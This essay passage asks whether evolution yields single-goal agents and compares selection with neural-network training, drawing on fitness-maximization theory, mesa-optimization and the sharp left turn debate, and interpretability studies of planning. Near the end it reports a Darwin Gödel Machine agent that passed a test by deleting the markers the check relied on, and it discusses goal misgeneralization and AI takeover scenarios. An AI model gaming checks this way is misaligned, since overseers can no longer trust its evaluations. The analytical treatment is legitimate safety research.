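Older ways of controlling behaviour persisted alongside newer ones. Wilson and Prescott describe the brain as layers in which the lower ones can work without the higher ones, for instance early in development or after brain damage. Engineers build machines in a similar way because layers make a machine reliable even if its parts are slow or noisy. The same brain lets a person pull a hand away from a hot pan by reflex, look for food because of hunger, and plan next month's meals.

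Even one drive may have no single target. According to Wilson and Prescott, researchers have found little evidence of brain mechanisms that defend a fixed value for the body's key variables. A stable value may instead be the point where several processes balance. From outside, this balance could look just like the pursuit of one goal, at least until something disturbed one of the processes.

In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander suggests, as a best guess about willpower, that planning competes with instincts for control of behaviour, and that which one wins depends on built-in rules and on which has led to more reward in the past. This fits the experience of planning to eat well and then finishing a bag of crisps.

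Planning makes people better at finding new ways to reach a goal. Someone who wants to become a doctor can spend ten years on it, move to another country and give up many pleasures. No other animal pursues such distant goals by such varied means. But a planner also needs goals, and the same person may plan a career, a seduction and a diet at different times of day. Each plan can be clear-cut even though the priority among them depends on mood and setting.

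Planning also lets people notice such conflicts and act on them. A dieter who avoids the steakhouse is protecting one goal from another, and people set up automatic savings for similar reasons. Other animals seem to lack this push towards consistency. But it would make humans more clear-cut agents overall only if the same priorities usually won, and planning can just as easily serve whichever drive is strongest at the moment. One could test this by offering people the same trade-offs between money, comfort and company in several settings, with either a few seconds or a day to decide. If planning unifies their goals, the slower choices should vary less across settings.

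### Selection closer to decisions

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has a much shorter path from genes to behaviour. It has 302 neurons, so a complete table of their connections would take about 90,000 bits. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that its genome can hold about 200 million bits, more than 2,000 times as much. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. If a long path were the main cause of messiness, this worm should be a clearer agent than a mouse, but most of its behaviour looks like responses to smells, touch and temperature. However, the worm, like bacteria, can hardly plan, so this isn't a fair test for animals with larger brains.

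Breeders can make selection more direct by making reproduction depend on one decision, as Mery and Kawecki did with their flies, but selection still acts through genes that affect other behaviour too. The lines selected for pineapple without learning had hardly changed their inborn preference after 46 generations. Mery and Kawecki suspect that a tendency to lay eggs where other flies had laid them interfered.

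Fully direct selection would measure each decision's effect on fitness and immediately adjust whatever produced the decision. No organism can do this, because most of the effect comes too late. Learning from reward comes closest because it can adjust an animal's decisions thousands of times in a life, but it does so based on sweetness, pain or company rather than fitness. The indirectness of selection therefore explains why animals pursue things other than fitness better than it explains why they pursue so many different things.

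## Whether fitness is a single goal that an individual could have

Even unlimited selection could turn animals into fitness-maximizers only if each animal had a single quantity to maximize. Behavioural ecologists routinely assume that such a quantity exists, but most population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, doubt that anyone can justify the assumption.

Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, points out that part of the disagreement comes from confusing two claims. The first is that selection raises a population's average fitness until it can go no higher. The second is that once evolution reaches equilibrium, each organism has whichever feasible design gives it the highest fitness. Only the second claim bears on whether an animal could have fitness as its goal, because it is about individuals.

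### Grafen's link between genes and goals

The biologist Alan Grafen has made the most sustained attempt to prove the claim about individuals. *Optimization of inclusive fitness* (Grafen, 2006) connects an equation for gene frequencies with the mathematics economists use for rational choice.

The equation comes from George Price. Give each individual a score p that depends on its genes, such as the share of its copies of a gene that are of one particular variant. Let w be its number of offspring. If inheritance is fair, so that every variant has the same chance of entering an egg or sperm, then

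expected change in average p = Cov(w, p) / average w.

The covariance is positive if individuals with high scores tend to have more offspring, so a variant spreads when its carriers have more offspring than average.

From economics, Grafen takes the optimization program, which consists of a set X of available options and a quantity m. An individual solves the program if it has the option in X with the highest m. Grafen first let m be an individual's expected number of offspring relative to the population average, and in 2006 extended the proof to inclusive fitness. Four links follow:

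1. If every individual has the best option, no gene frequency tends to change, and no other available option would spread if it appeared.
2. If all individuals fall equally short of the best option, no gene frequency tends to change, but a better option would spread if it appeared.
3. If individuals differ in m, genes that go with a higher m become more common.
4. If no gene frequency tends to change and no available option would spread, every individual has the best option.

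The links concern what organisms do, not how they do it. Grafen notes that an organism facing uncertainty could solve the program only by behaving like a decision-maker that starts with correct probabilities, updates them perfectly on new evidence and picks the action with the highest average payoff. An adaptation-executor would also satisfy the links if its cues led it to the same actions.

The proof needs strong assumptions. It leaves out mutation and requires the genes in question to all be inherited in the same way. Everyone must face the same set of problems, and an option's payoff must not depend on how common that option is. The effects of different individuals on somebody's fitness must also be additive, which Grafen admits is not realistic in general.

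Grafen gives an example from social insects in which effects on fitness are not additive. A female can raise two daughters, or help her sister raise four instead of two. If she values her sister's daughters three-quarters as much as her own, she gives up 2 and gains only 1.5, so she should not help. But suppose each female's daughters will found a nest together, which succeeds 10% of the time with two founders and 60% with four. Counted in successful nests, she gives up 0.1 and gains 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375, so she should help. A biologist can work out the right answer in this case, but no general method would have produced it.

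Lehmann and Rousset (2020) conclude in *When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?* that individuals appear to maximize their inclusive fitness, to a first approximation, when selection is weak. Selection is weak in this sense when the competing designs differ little in their effects. Small effects roughly add up, even where large ones don't. The result therefore gives no reason to think that stronger selection would bring individuals closer to maximizing inclusive fitness.

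### Coming to rest somewhere else

Birch accepts Grafen's mathematics but denies that the links show where evolution will end up. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects people against malaria, while two copies cause severe anaemia. Suppose people without the variant have 90% of the fitness of those with one copy, and people with two have 20%. The variant will settle at one in nine copies of the gene. Only about 20% of people will then have exactly one copy, the fittest combination, however long selection continues, because parents with one copy each keep having some children with none or two.

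A population can also lose the best design after every member has it. If everyone had exactly one copy of the allele, everyone would have the best design and Grafen's conditions for rest would hold, but half of the next generation would have either no copies or two.

The biologist Peter Hammerstein gives a partial answer. He compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, which depend on genetic details, before it reaches a final stop where every individual does as well as it can. A mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would move the population on from a temporary stop. But this can happen only if such a mutation arises and the environment stays the same for long enough. Hammerstein's answer doesn't apply to Grafen's proof, because the proof leaves out mutation.

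Grafen himself has drawn attention to these cases, but in 2014 he still thought that biologists should generally expect something close to fitness maximization. Birch considers this an overstatement. He seems right, since the links hold both in populations that approach an optimum and in populations that never do. Birch proposes working backwards from traits known to be nearly optimal and asking which conditions made that possible. Wasp sex ratios would be a good place to start.

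### Okasha's common purpose

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that an organism can sensibly be treated as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose". Its traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, usually survival and reproduction. If some traits existed to serve one end and others to defeat it, a biologist could give a purpose to each trait but not to the whole organism. Okasha compares this to explaining people's behavior by their beliefs and desires, which works only if those beliefs and desires fit together reasonably well.

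This condition is easier to meet than crisp agency. A heart, a fear of snakes and a taste for salt may all exist because they promoted reproduction, even if nothing in the animal ever weighs one against another. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down every day. They follow the light, and experimenters can steer them with lamps, so their goal can be described as keeping the light constant. But the behaviour probably exists because it helps them avoid predators. All of an animal's behaviours could share the ultimate function of promoting fitness while each had a different immediate goal.

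Gardner (2019), reviewing Okasha's book, complains that it concentrates on whether organisms really fit the description of an agent. Gardner thinks the concept is justified if it helps biologists form testable hypotheses. That is a good reason to keep using it. A biologist who asks what a rat would gain by killing a malformed pup may well predict correctly when rats do so. But a correct prediction would show at most that the rat's traits have a common purpose, because a fixed response to malformed pups would confirm the same prediction.

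### Genes that leave by different routes

Tooby and Cosmides point out in a footnote to their 1990 paper that sexual reproduction threatens this common purpose. It divides an organism's genes into sets that can reproduce in different circumstances or with different probabilities. For each set, selection favours changes to the organism that help that set spread, even if they hinder the others. They conclude that nothing an individual does can maximize fitness for all its genes at once, so fitness must belong to a gene, a set of genes or a design with a specified kind of inheritance. Strictly, then, nobody can say what a fitness-maximizer would do without specifying which genes' fitness it maximizes.

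Under Grafen's rules for counting reproductive success, a man with three sons and one daughter scores 4 for the genes on most of his chromosomes. He scores 1 for genes on his X chromosome, which only his daughter receives, and 3 for those on his Y chromosome, which only his sons receive. He scores 0 for the genes in his mitochondria, because children get these from their mothers. Different sets of his genes would therefore spread best through different families.

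Breeding experiments with house mice have measured a much sharper conflict. Some mice carry a group of linked genes called the t haplotype. A male with one copy passes it to about 90% of his offspring instead of half, because it disables most of the sperm that lack it. In many versions, embryos with two copies die. When two carriers of such a version mate, about 90% of the embryos get a copy from the father and half get one from the mother, so about 45% get two and die. The t haplotype gains from its effect on sperm, while most of the father's other genes lose from the deaths.

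Stronger selection would not settle this conflict, because it would act on both sides. Grafen expects the larger set of genes to prevail in most cases. Complex adaptations need many genes, and most genes share the same route to the next generation, so a small set can seldom produce one. Mutations in other genes can also often suppress the small set's effects. So it is reasonable to treat a mouse as having roughly the goal that suits most of its genes. Genetic conflict is also a poor explanation for messy everyday behaviour. When a mouse is torn between hunger and fear of a cat, nearly all its genes would benefit from the same compromise.

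### When success depends on what others do

Selection can also lower the average fitness of a population. Suppose animals meet in pairs over food worth 4 units of fitness. Two peaceful animals share it and get 2 each. An aggressive animal takes all 4 from a peaceful one, but two aggressive animals fight, which leaves each with −1 on average. In a peaceful population, an aggressive newcomer gets twice as much as anyone else, so aggression spreads. It stops spreading when two-thirds of the animals are aggressive. Both kinds then average about 0.67 units, compared with 2 when every animal was peaceful.

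This refutes the claim about average fitness but not the claim about individuals. At the end, no animal could do better by switching, given what the others are doing, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Birch notes that one can preserve a version of Grafen's result by counting the rest of the population's behaviour as part of each individual's environment, as Gardner and John Welch suggested in 2011. But the best option can then change as soon as the population does.

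In some cases the fittest strategy never stops changing. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that male side-blotched lizards in California have three mating strategies, each linked to a throat colour. Orange males hold large territories and take females from blue males. Yellow males look like females and sneak into the large territories to mate. Blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males away. Each strategy becomes more common when the one it beats is common, and then gives way to the one that beats it. This cycle occurs in the population, so each lizard might still have consistent preferences, unlike some honeybees, whose individual preferences are circular. But selection has no final strategy to move the lizards towards, and stronger selection would only speed up the cycle.

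### Wet years and dry years

Risk creates a different problem, because what is best for an individual can differ from what is best for its lineage. Suppose each year is wet with probability 0.6 and dry otherwise, and animals must commit to a type before they know which. Type W leaves 3 offspring in a wet year and 0.5 in a dry one, and type D does the reverse. On average, a W has 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.0 offspring and a D has 1.5.

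An animal that wanted as many offspring as possible would always choose W. But everyone in a lineage gets the same weather, and a lineage grows by multiplication, so one bad year shrinks the base for all later growth. Over a long period, 60% of years will be wet, and a lineage of Ws will multiply each year by about

3^0.6 × 0.5^0.4 = 1.47.

If a fraction x of the lineage chooses W, its members average 0.5 + 2.5x offspring in wet years and 3 − 2.5x in dry years. The long-run growth rate is highest when

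0.6 × log(0.5 + 2.5x) + 0.4 × log(3 − 2.5x)

is highest, which happens at x = 0.64. The last column of the table shows how many descendants one founder would have after ten years, six of them wet.

| Lineage | Offspring per member, wet year | Offspring per member, dry year | Expected offspring per member | Growth per year | Descendants after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All W | 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.47 | 46 |
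| All D | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.02 | 1.3 |
| Half W | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 269 |
| 64% W | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.82 | 1.79 | 329 |

The all-W lineage still has the highest expected number of descendants after ten years, 2¹⁰ or 1,024. More than a third of that figure comes from the case where all ten years are wet, which has a probability of about 1 in 165. Typical histories contain dry years, so selection favours a heritable rule that makes each animal independently choose W with probability 0.64. Some desert plants do something similar by letting only some of their seeds germinate in any one year.

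About a third of the animals then take the option with fewer expected offspring. William Cooper and Robert Kaplan called this "coin-flipping altruism" in 1982, because those individuals seem to sacrifice their own reproduction for the success of their lineage.

Whether they sacrifice anything depends on how one counts. Grafen, in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, argues that offspring should count relative to the rest of the population. One offspring in a population of ten is a tenth of the next generation's starting stock, while a thousand in a population of a million are only a thousandth. If 64% of the population chooses W, the average animal has 2.1 offspring in a wet year and 1.4 in a dry one. The expected relative success of a W is then

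0.6 × 3/2.1 + 0.4 × 0.5/1.4 = 1,

and that of a D is

0.6 × 0.5/2.1 + 0.4 × 3/1.4 = 1.

By this measure nobody sacrifices anything. A D is less likely to have a good year, but its good years come when others do badly, so each of its offspring is a larger share of the population.

### Odds that look the same to the individual

The result depends on all the animals having the same weather. If each animal lived in its own small patch, with an independent 60% chance of being wet, good and bad luck would cancel out across a large population, and the all-W lineage would double every year and displace the others. An animal's own odds would be the same in both cases, so it could not work out what to do from those odds alone.

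Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, discusses a more extreme example from Robson. Under option A, a single coin toss determines whether all individuals have 9 offspring or all have 1. Under option B, each individual tosses its own coin and has 8.5 or 1. An individual that cared only about its own number of offspring would choose A, which offers the same odds and a higher maximum. But selection favours individuals that choose B, because their lineage grows 4.75-fold every generation. A lineage that chooses A grows 9-fold over a typical pair of generations, or 3-fold per generation.

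Okasha explains that we can describe these individuals as rational if we assume that they care about their number of offspring relative to everyone else's, because they then maximize an expected value in the ordinary way. He doubts that evolution could often produce such a goal, since an animal would have to track how many offspring the whole population was having. Selection may at best produce creatures that care about their own offspring, or about food and sex, and their choices may then violate the standard rules for choice under risk.

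The theory depends on details of the life cycle. Robson and Robalino report that the difference between shared and individual risk disappeared in a 2013 model in which births and deaths could happen at any time and did not depend on age. It generally reappeared in a 2019 model in which births and deaths depended on age. Experiments by Ryan Oprea and Robalino in 2024 found that people treat the two kinds of risk differently, even when they share the outcome only with others in the laboratory. This fits the theory, although people could also have learned to dislike shared risk.

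### Would strong selection at least produce consistency?

Individuals that don't maximize fitness could still have some other consistent goal. Yudkowsky has argued that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent, because strong optimization removes strategies that are certain to do worse than an alternative. Suppose an animal prefers nest site B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will use a little energy to move to a site it prefers. It can move from A to B to C and back to A, ending up where it started with less energy. An animal that stayed at A would have done better whatever else happened.

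The same reasoning applies to trade-offs, which are the hardest test of whether an agent has a single goal. Suppose a bird will spend an extra minute in the woods for 1 gram of seeds, but won't spend an equally dangerous extra minute in a field for 3 grams. It could get 2 more grams for the same danger by moving one minute from the woods to the field. Selection should favour birds that trade food against danger at the same rate in both places. This is the best reason to expect strong selection to reduce messiness, and it applies even if the bird knows nothing about descendants.

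However, the argument works only if the animal meets situations in which its inconsistency leads to a loss, and the loss is large enough to outweigh genetic drift. Mutation must be able to produce a more consistent design without increasing the brain's energy use by more than the consistency saves. Selection must also act on many kinds of loss at once. If only one kind ever occurs, a special reflex that prevents it will spread just as well as a general habit of consistency.

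An agent can avoid sure losses even without a complete ranking of its options. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that an agent may have no preference between two options without regarding them as equal, so that slightly improving one would not make the agent prefer it. Such an agent can avoid a sure loss by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

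Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in 2018. He argued that coherence alone doesn't imply that an agent pursues anything. One can invent a utility function for a robot that only twitches, by assigning 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to all others. The robot is then perfectly coherent, but nobody would say that it has a goal in the ordinary sense.

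Grace replies that real agents seldom start from such a function. If an agent already cares somewhat about things in the world, and keeps losing them through inconsistency, it is under pressure to become more consistent about them, which usually makes it more goal-directed. The reply is persuasive for animals, because selection determines which losses matter. An animal that only twitched would starve, however coherent it was. But the pressure acts directly on what the animal achieves, and only indirectly on what it wants. The bird could trade seeds against danger at the right rate because it weighs them up, or because it has a well-tuned habit for each place.

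An individual may even need inconsistent wants to get consistent results, as in Samuelson and Swinkels's example of the steak. If the bird overestimates the danger only in the field, it will need a stronger taste for seeds there to compensate. Strong selection could then make the bird's motives less coherent, and this would make its behaviour more coherent, as measured by the food it actually gets and the danger it actually faces.

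In the example of wet and dry years, the coherence is in the inherited rule of choosing W with probability 0.64. This rule consistently maximizes long-run growth, and lineages that follow a different rule almost certainly fall behind eventually. If one assumes that a single animal wants offspring, it looks incoherent, because about a third of the time it gives up 2.0 expected offspring for 1.5. An agent maximizing its expected number of offspring would never do better by choosing at random than by taking the better option.

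The animal looks coherent again if one assumes that it wants relative success, but that goal would not give it a reason to use the coin. When 64% of the others choose W, both options are equally good and it could pick either. When only half do, W is worth 1.14 and D 0.86, so it should choose W. An animal that pursued relative success would therefore need to know what the rest of the population was about to do. If it inherited the coin instead, it could act without any knowledge of the others, the weather or its descendants, and its lineage would grow as fast as any rule allows.

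## What trained neural networks add to the evidence

Natural selection can influence an animal's choices only through what the animal inherits. Training a neural network is more direct, because gradient descent adjusts the connections that produce its decisions. If animals are messy agents because selection shapes their decisions so indirectly, trained networks should be clearer ones. But most people who compare evolution with AI training have instead argued about whether a trained system will pursue the goal its developers chose.

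### How people became a warning about AI

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues used human evolution to explain a risk in machine learning. Training searches for a network that scores well on an objective the developers chose. The resulting network might itself be an optimizer, searching through possible actions for those that do well on an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective need only have led to good scores during training, so it may differ from the developers' objective. Natural selection produced something similar in humans. Most organisms, such as plants, only run inherited routines, but humans also work out how to reach goals, and those goals are not fitness.

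Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky on AI risk, made the comparison more alarming in a 2022 essay. He predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. Soares observes that apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became able to reason about genes, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes. Two forum writers debate this passage in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the argument in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

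This argument is about which goal a trained system ends up with, but the human example also suggests that the system may not have just one. Selection left people with many wants, and DragonGod argued from this that AI systems won't have a single fixed goal either.

One commenter argued that the warning doesn't require a single goal, only drives abstract enough to leave the choice of actions open. Curiosity, altruism and fear of death are as old as humanity, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only recently, without any new drive. An AI with ten such drives could also use new abilities to do things that nobody saw in training. Having many drives would still matter, because they might conflict.

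### Two training runs

Pope argues that ancestral and modern people are two training runs of the same learning system on different data, because each brain learns from birth, in the world it is born into, from rewards such as the taste of food. On this view, modern people are not a case of one system behaving differently after training. AI developers, by contrast, usually train one network and then use it in new situations.

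Pope also calculates that a human brain updating itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates for each generation of selection. To repeat the human result, developers would have to build a learner whose reward function omits what they want, give it about a billion times more optimization than the process that designed it, and leave it unsupervised. Pope compares this to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other carmakers could learn nothing from its exploding cars.

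Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. The objection seems fair, since a past case can be informative even if only part of it carries over. Humans show that a learner with stand-in rewards, such as sweetness, can fail to want what those rewards stood for, even once it understands the connection. Developers similarly substitute one reward for another when they reward a model for answers that human raters like instead of answers that are true. We can learn much less from the human case about a network that receives exactly the right reward, because no human ever received such a reward.

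Some critics of the comparison add that our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not favour brains that desired it, while a language model has read a great deal about what people want before developers start rewarding it. One defender replied that gradient descent is as blind as selection. On this view, it makes whatever small changes improve the score and has no separate store of values to edit, so it should build up a mess of mechanisms that later training does not tidy. As an example, the defender said that language models trained only to continue a text are hard to retrain to fill a gap in the middle, although they learn this easily if their training includes gaps from the start. This is thin evidence about goals, but it does concern how orderly a trained mind would be, which most of the debate ignores.

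### Fitness as a measure and as a target

In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Kaj Sotala questions whether selection ever targeted fitness, using the example of a breeder who likes pale moths. In a group of 100 moths, 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the pale variant. The breeder lets all the pale moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones breed. In the next generation, the pale variant makes up 67.5% of the copies. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies, the pale variant has a fitness of 45 and the dark one has a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the fitness figures only measure how strong that selection was.

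In nature, the trait that selection favours keeps changing, as it does for the side-blotched lizards. In Sotala's example, selection first favours bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote, and later favours bacteria that make neither. Sotala concludes that selection favoured particular traits in humans, such as wanting sex, wanting children and protecting them, and that most people still have those traits. Contraception changed less than it seems, because people limited their families long before it, sometimes by infanticide. Foragers, for whom children were more of a burden, had smaller families than farmers. Sotala expects an AI trained on one constant target to stick to it even better than people, who have many competing wants.

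One commenter replied that a breeder who chooses a colour determines which moths are fit, whereas in the wild, survival and reproduction determine which colour spreads. Another pointed out that selection always favours rules such as "grow long fur if it is cold and short fur if it is warm", and that one could write out fitness as an enormous list of such rules. The behaviour that training favours can also change with circumstances. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself is still rewarded for winning, but a trick may stop working once its opponents can counter it. The first commenter agreed that people have kept their old drives, but said the warning had always been about drives that persist while their consequences change.

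Sotala accepted this weaker claim and objected only to a stronger one, that an AI will by default depart so far from its training that its behaviour becomes unrecognizable. The commenters are right that fitness explains which traits spread, but Sotala's point is more useful for explaining why people have so many goals. The Go program gets its reward for the same thing in every game, while our ancestors inherited separate desires that selection strengthened for different reasons. If that is why people have many goals, a system trained on one unchanging target should have fewer. But today's language models have several targets, because developers train them to predict text, please raters, follow rules and pass tests.

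### An offer that people would refuse

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans are an evolutionary success. Cannell estimates that they have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. If intelligence tended to turn animals away from reproduction, archaeologists should have found the ruins of intelligent species that died out, and they haven't. Cannell judges success by the whole population, so the argument allows for many individuals neglecting their fitness.

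The forum writer TekhneMakre answered with an imaginary gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, while each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. The gene would spread even if it led to extinction, so selection doesn't favour large populations as such. In the later dialogue, TekhneMakre stopped calling people "misaligned" with evolution, because evolution has no goals, and proposed "selection-misalignment" for cases where a process selects for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. Cannell conceded that safety in numbers requires power to stay spread out. An AI that took over the world would be like a medieval person who did so by magic, and Cannell put the chance that the result would still be good for human genes at only 50% to 90%.

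Soares had proposed a blunter test in 2022, in which somebody offers to kill you and use your atoms to build the best possible machine for spreading your genes. A fitness-maximizer would accept, but almost everyone would refuse, which is convincing evidence that people don't have fitness as their goal. But a person who lived only for sugar would refuse too, so the test doesn't show how many goals people have. Soares added that he would gladly accept a machine that pursued what he would want if he knew more and had thought longer. That offer makes sense only if his wants could be combined into one consistent target.

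### How much the human case adds

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, asked whether the human case adds anything to the more general argument that training can only constrain behaviour in the situations it includes. Rohin Shah replied with the example of three animals. One maximizes its fitness, one wants to fill the universe with its DNA, and one wants as much fertile sex as possible. All three would have done well in the ancestral environment, so selection there could not have favoured one over the others. Shah added that real organisms maximize none of these things, because they are adaptation-executors. He agreed that the human case adds little evidence for someone who already accepts the general argument.

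Garfinkel found the human case mildly reassuring. Evolution selected against random violence, and most people today are very reluctant to kill, even though high estimates suggest that the average ancestor killed about 0.25 people. But a few people lack this reluctance, and it is weaker when the killing is done by drone strike than with a rock. Garfinkel gave the result a B minus, which Shah thought was probably too generous.

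Garfinkel also observed that humans who cared about nothing except their genes would be a more worrying precedent. They would have exactly the goal that selection favoured and would sacrifice everything else to it. So whether a system has a single goal can matter as much as whether it has the intended one.

### Two ways of changing a mind

Shah suggested studying language models instead, because researchers understand a model's "ancestral environment" much better than that of humans. How much such studies can say about selection depends on how gradient descent differs from it. Let L be a network's error on a batch of examples and w the strength of one connection. Each update makes the change

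new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where ∂L/∂w is how quickly the error grows as w increases, and η is a small step size. If strengthening a connection would increase the error, the update weakens it. Every connection gets its own correction.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What it adjusts | How common each gene is | The connections that produce decisions |
| Feedback per update | How many offspring each individual left | A separate correction for each connection |
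| Number of updates | About 80,000 generations in two million years of human ancestry | About 94,000 for GPT-3, a language model from 2020 |
| Noise | Accidents and genetic drift | The choice of examples, which larger batches average out |
| What happens to learned skills | Death erases them, except for what culture passes on | Each update builds on the last |
| Shifts in the environment | Climate, rivals and prey keep changing | Developers choose the training data, but users bring new situations |

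Natural selection and GPT-3's training involve surprisingly similar numbers of updates, but each update to GPT-3 carries far more detail because it corrects about 175 billion adjustable numbers. Many of those corrections overlap, so counting them doesn't measure how much information an update carries. Still, selection provides nothing like a separate correction for each part of a brain.

Some of this advantage disappears when developers reward only a final result. If an AI agent takes 1,000 steps to write a program and gets one score at the end, the score doesn't show which steps helped, just as an animal's number of offspring doesn't show which of its decisions helped. But training still changes the network that made the decisions.

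Cannell prefers to compare evolution with the whole AI industry. Researchers vary the code that specifies a network's design and learning rule, and copy whatever works, as evolution does with genomes. Training the network then corresponds to learning within one lifetime. This comparison describes the design of AI systems well, and it implies that they too undergo indirect selection. But a network's decisions still develop differently from an organism's, because developers can choose the network's rewards and keep what it has learned.

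### Searching faster for the wrong thing

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares selection with faster kinds of adaptation in a mathematical model. The model resembles the example of wet and dry years, except that animals that make the wrong choice leave no offspring. A lineage then grows fastest if the share of its members choosing each option equals that option's probability of success. In the main example, the best share for one option has just risen from 40% to 60%, but only one animal in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the new share.

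Lo and Zhao simulated how long the population takes to eliminate 99% of the growth it loses by behaving wrongly. Selection alone takes about 145 generations. If the other animals also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation and passing on the improvement, it takes 22 generations. If they also try one new variant per generation, which closes up to half the gap, it takes 6.2.

The faster methods help only if they aim at the right target. Suppose that an evaluator wrongly treats 55% as ideal. The learning animals will settle at 55%, and trying more variants will only get them there sooner. The lineage that stays at 60% has a growth advantage of

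0.6 × ln(0.6/0.55) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.0051

per generation, so it would need about 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population. Selection does eventually correct the mistake, because it depends on actual offspring and not on the evaluator's opinion.

Lo and Zhao give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. A test checked whether agents had falsely reported using a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on.

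In the model, behaviour is a single number that is assumed to move towards the evaluator's target. The model can show that direct and rapid adaptation doesn't correct a bad target, but it can't show whether such adaptation produces one goal or many.

### Coins, boxes and rhymes

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that a network trained with the correct reward can still learn the wrong behaviour. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles on the way. Putting the coin elsewhere in a few percent of the training levels made this much less common. As with Carlsmith's gold coins, more varied training helped where more of the same training would not have. The experiment doesn't settle whether the agents had a goal of reaching the end or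 just a well-practised habit of running right.

Looking for planning inside a network can help tell a goal from a habit. The commenter who wrote about smallpox predicted that AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players, would turn out to have many separate drives for different situations and no general drive to win. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, a similar program for chess, as it chose moves without the program's usual search. In puzzles where the network identified a single best line of play, they could predict the best move two turns later from its internal activity with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activity for the square of a future move also had an unusually large effect on the network's current move.

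In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network had been trained by reward alone, without any built-in method of planning. They identified internal signals for where the network was about to move and where it would push each box. When they altered those signals, the network often followed the altered plan.

These networks do more than run fixed responses, which shows that training a system directly on its decisions can produce flexible ways of reaching a goal. But their environments have only one objective, so they never have to trade one goal off against another. The chess network may also still combine looking ahead with thousands of learned responses to particular positions.

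Language models meet a much wider range of situations. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku picks candidate rhymes before it starts a line of verse. When they suppressed the candidate "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". A clear-cut agent would also find another route when its first was blocked, but the goal of finding a rhyme came from the user's request, and the model may pursue something unrelated with the next request. The experiment is consistent with both a single goal of doing what users ask and a large set of context-bound goals.

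### Do capable models make consistent mistakes?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent systems tend to be less coherent, citing humans as clever creatures whose behaviour is inconsistent and often self-defeating. Hägele and colleagues tested the idea on AI systems by measuring error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies from run to run. They gave programming tasks and questions about science and AI safety to several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each task or question.

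Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was more error-incoherent than the shorter half, although about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

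In an experiment more relevant to goals, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

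The pseudonymous writer RobertM replied in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that a small network in this experiment is biased because it lacks ability, and not because it has another goal. RobertM also pointed out that in another family of models, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. The measure itself can mislead as well, because it is a share of the total error. Some invented numbers show how:

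| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Large | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Large, averaging ten attempts | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.055 | 9% |

The large model's answers vary half as much as the small model's, but its error-incoherence is twice as high. The last row reflects a real result from Hägele and colleagues. When they averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group and bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent can't average its attempts after it has already deleted a file.

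*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why longer attempts disagree more with each other. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long argument can make more of them look plausible. The experiment can't rule out that this feature of the questions causes the extra disagreement, whatever the models are like.

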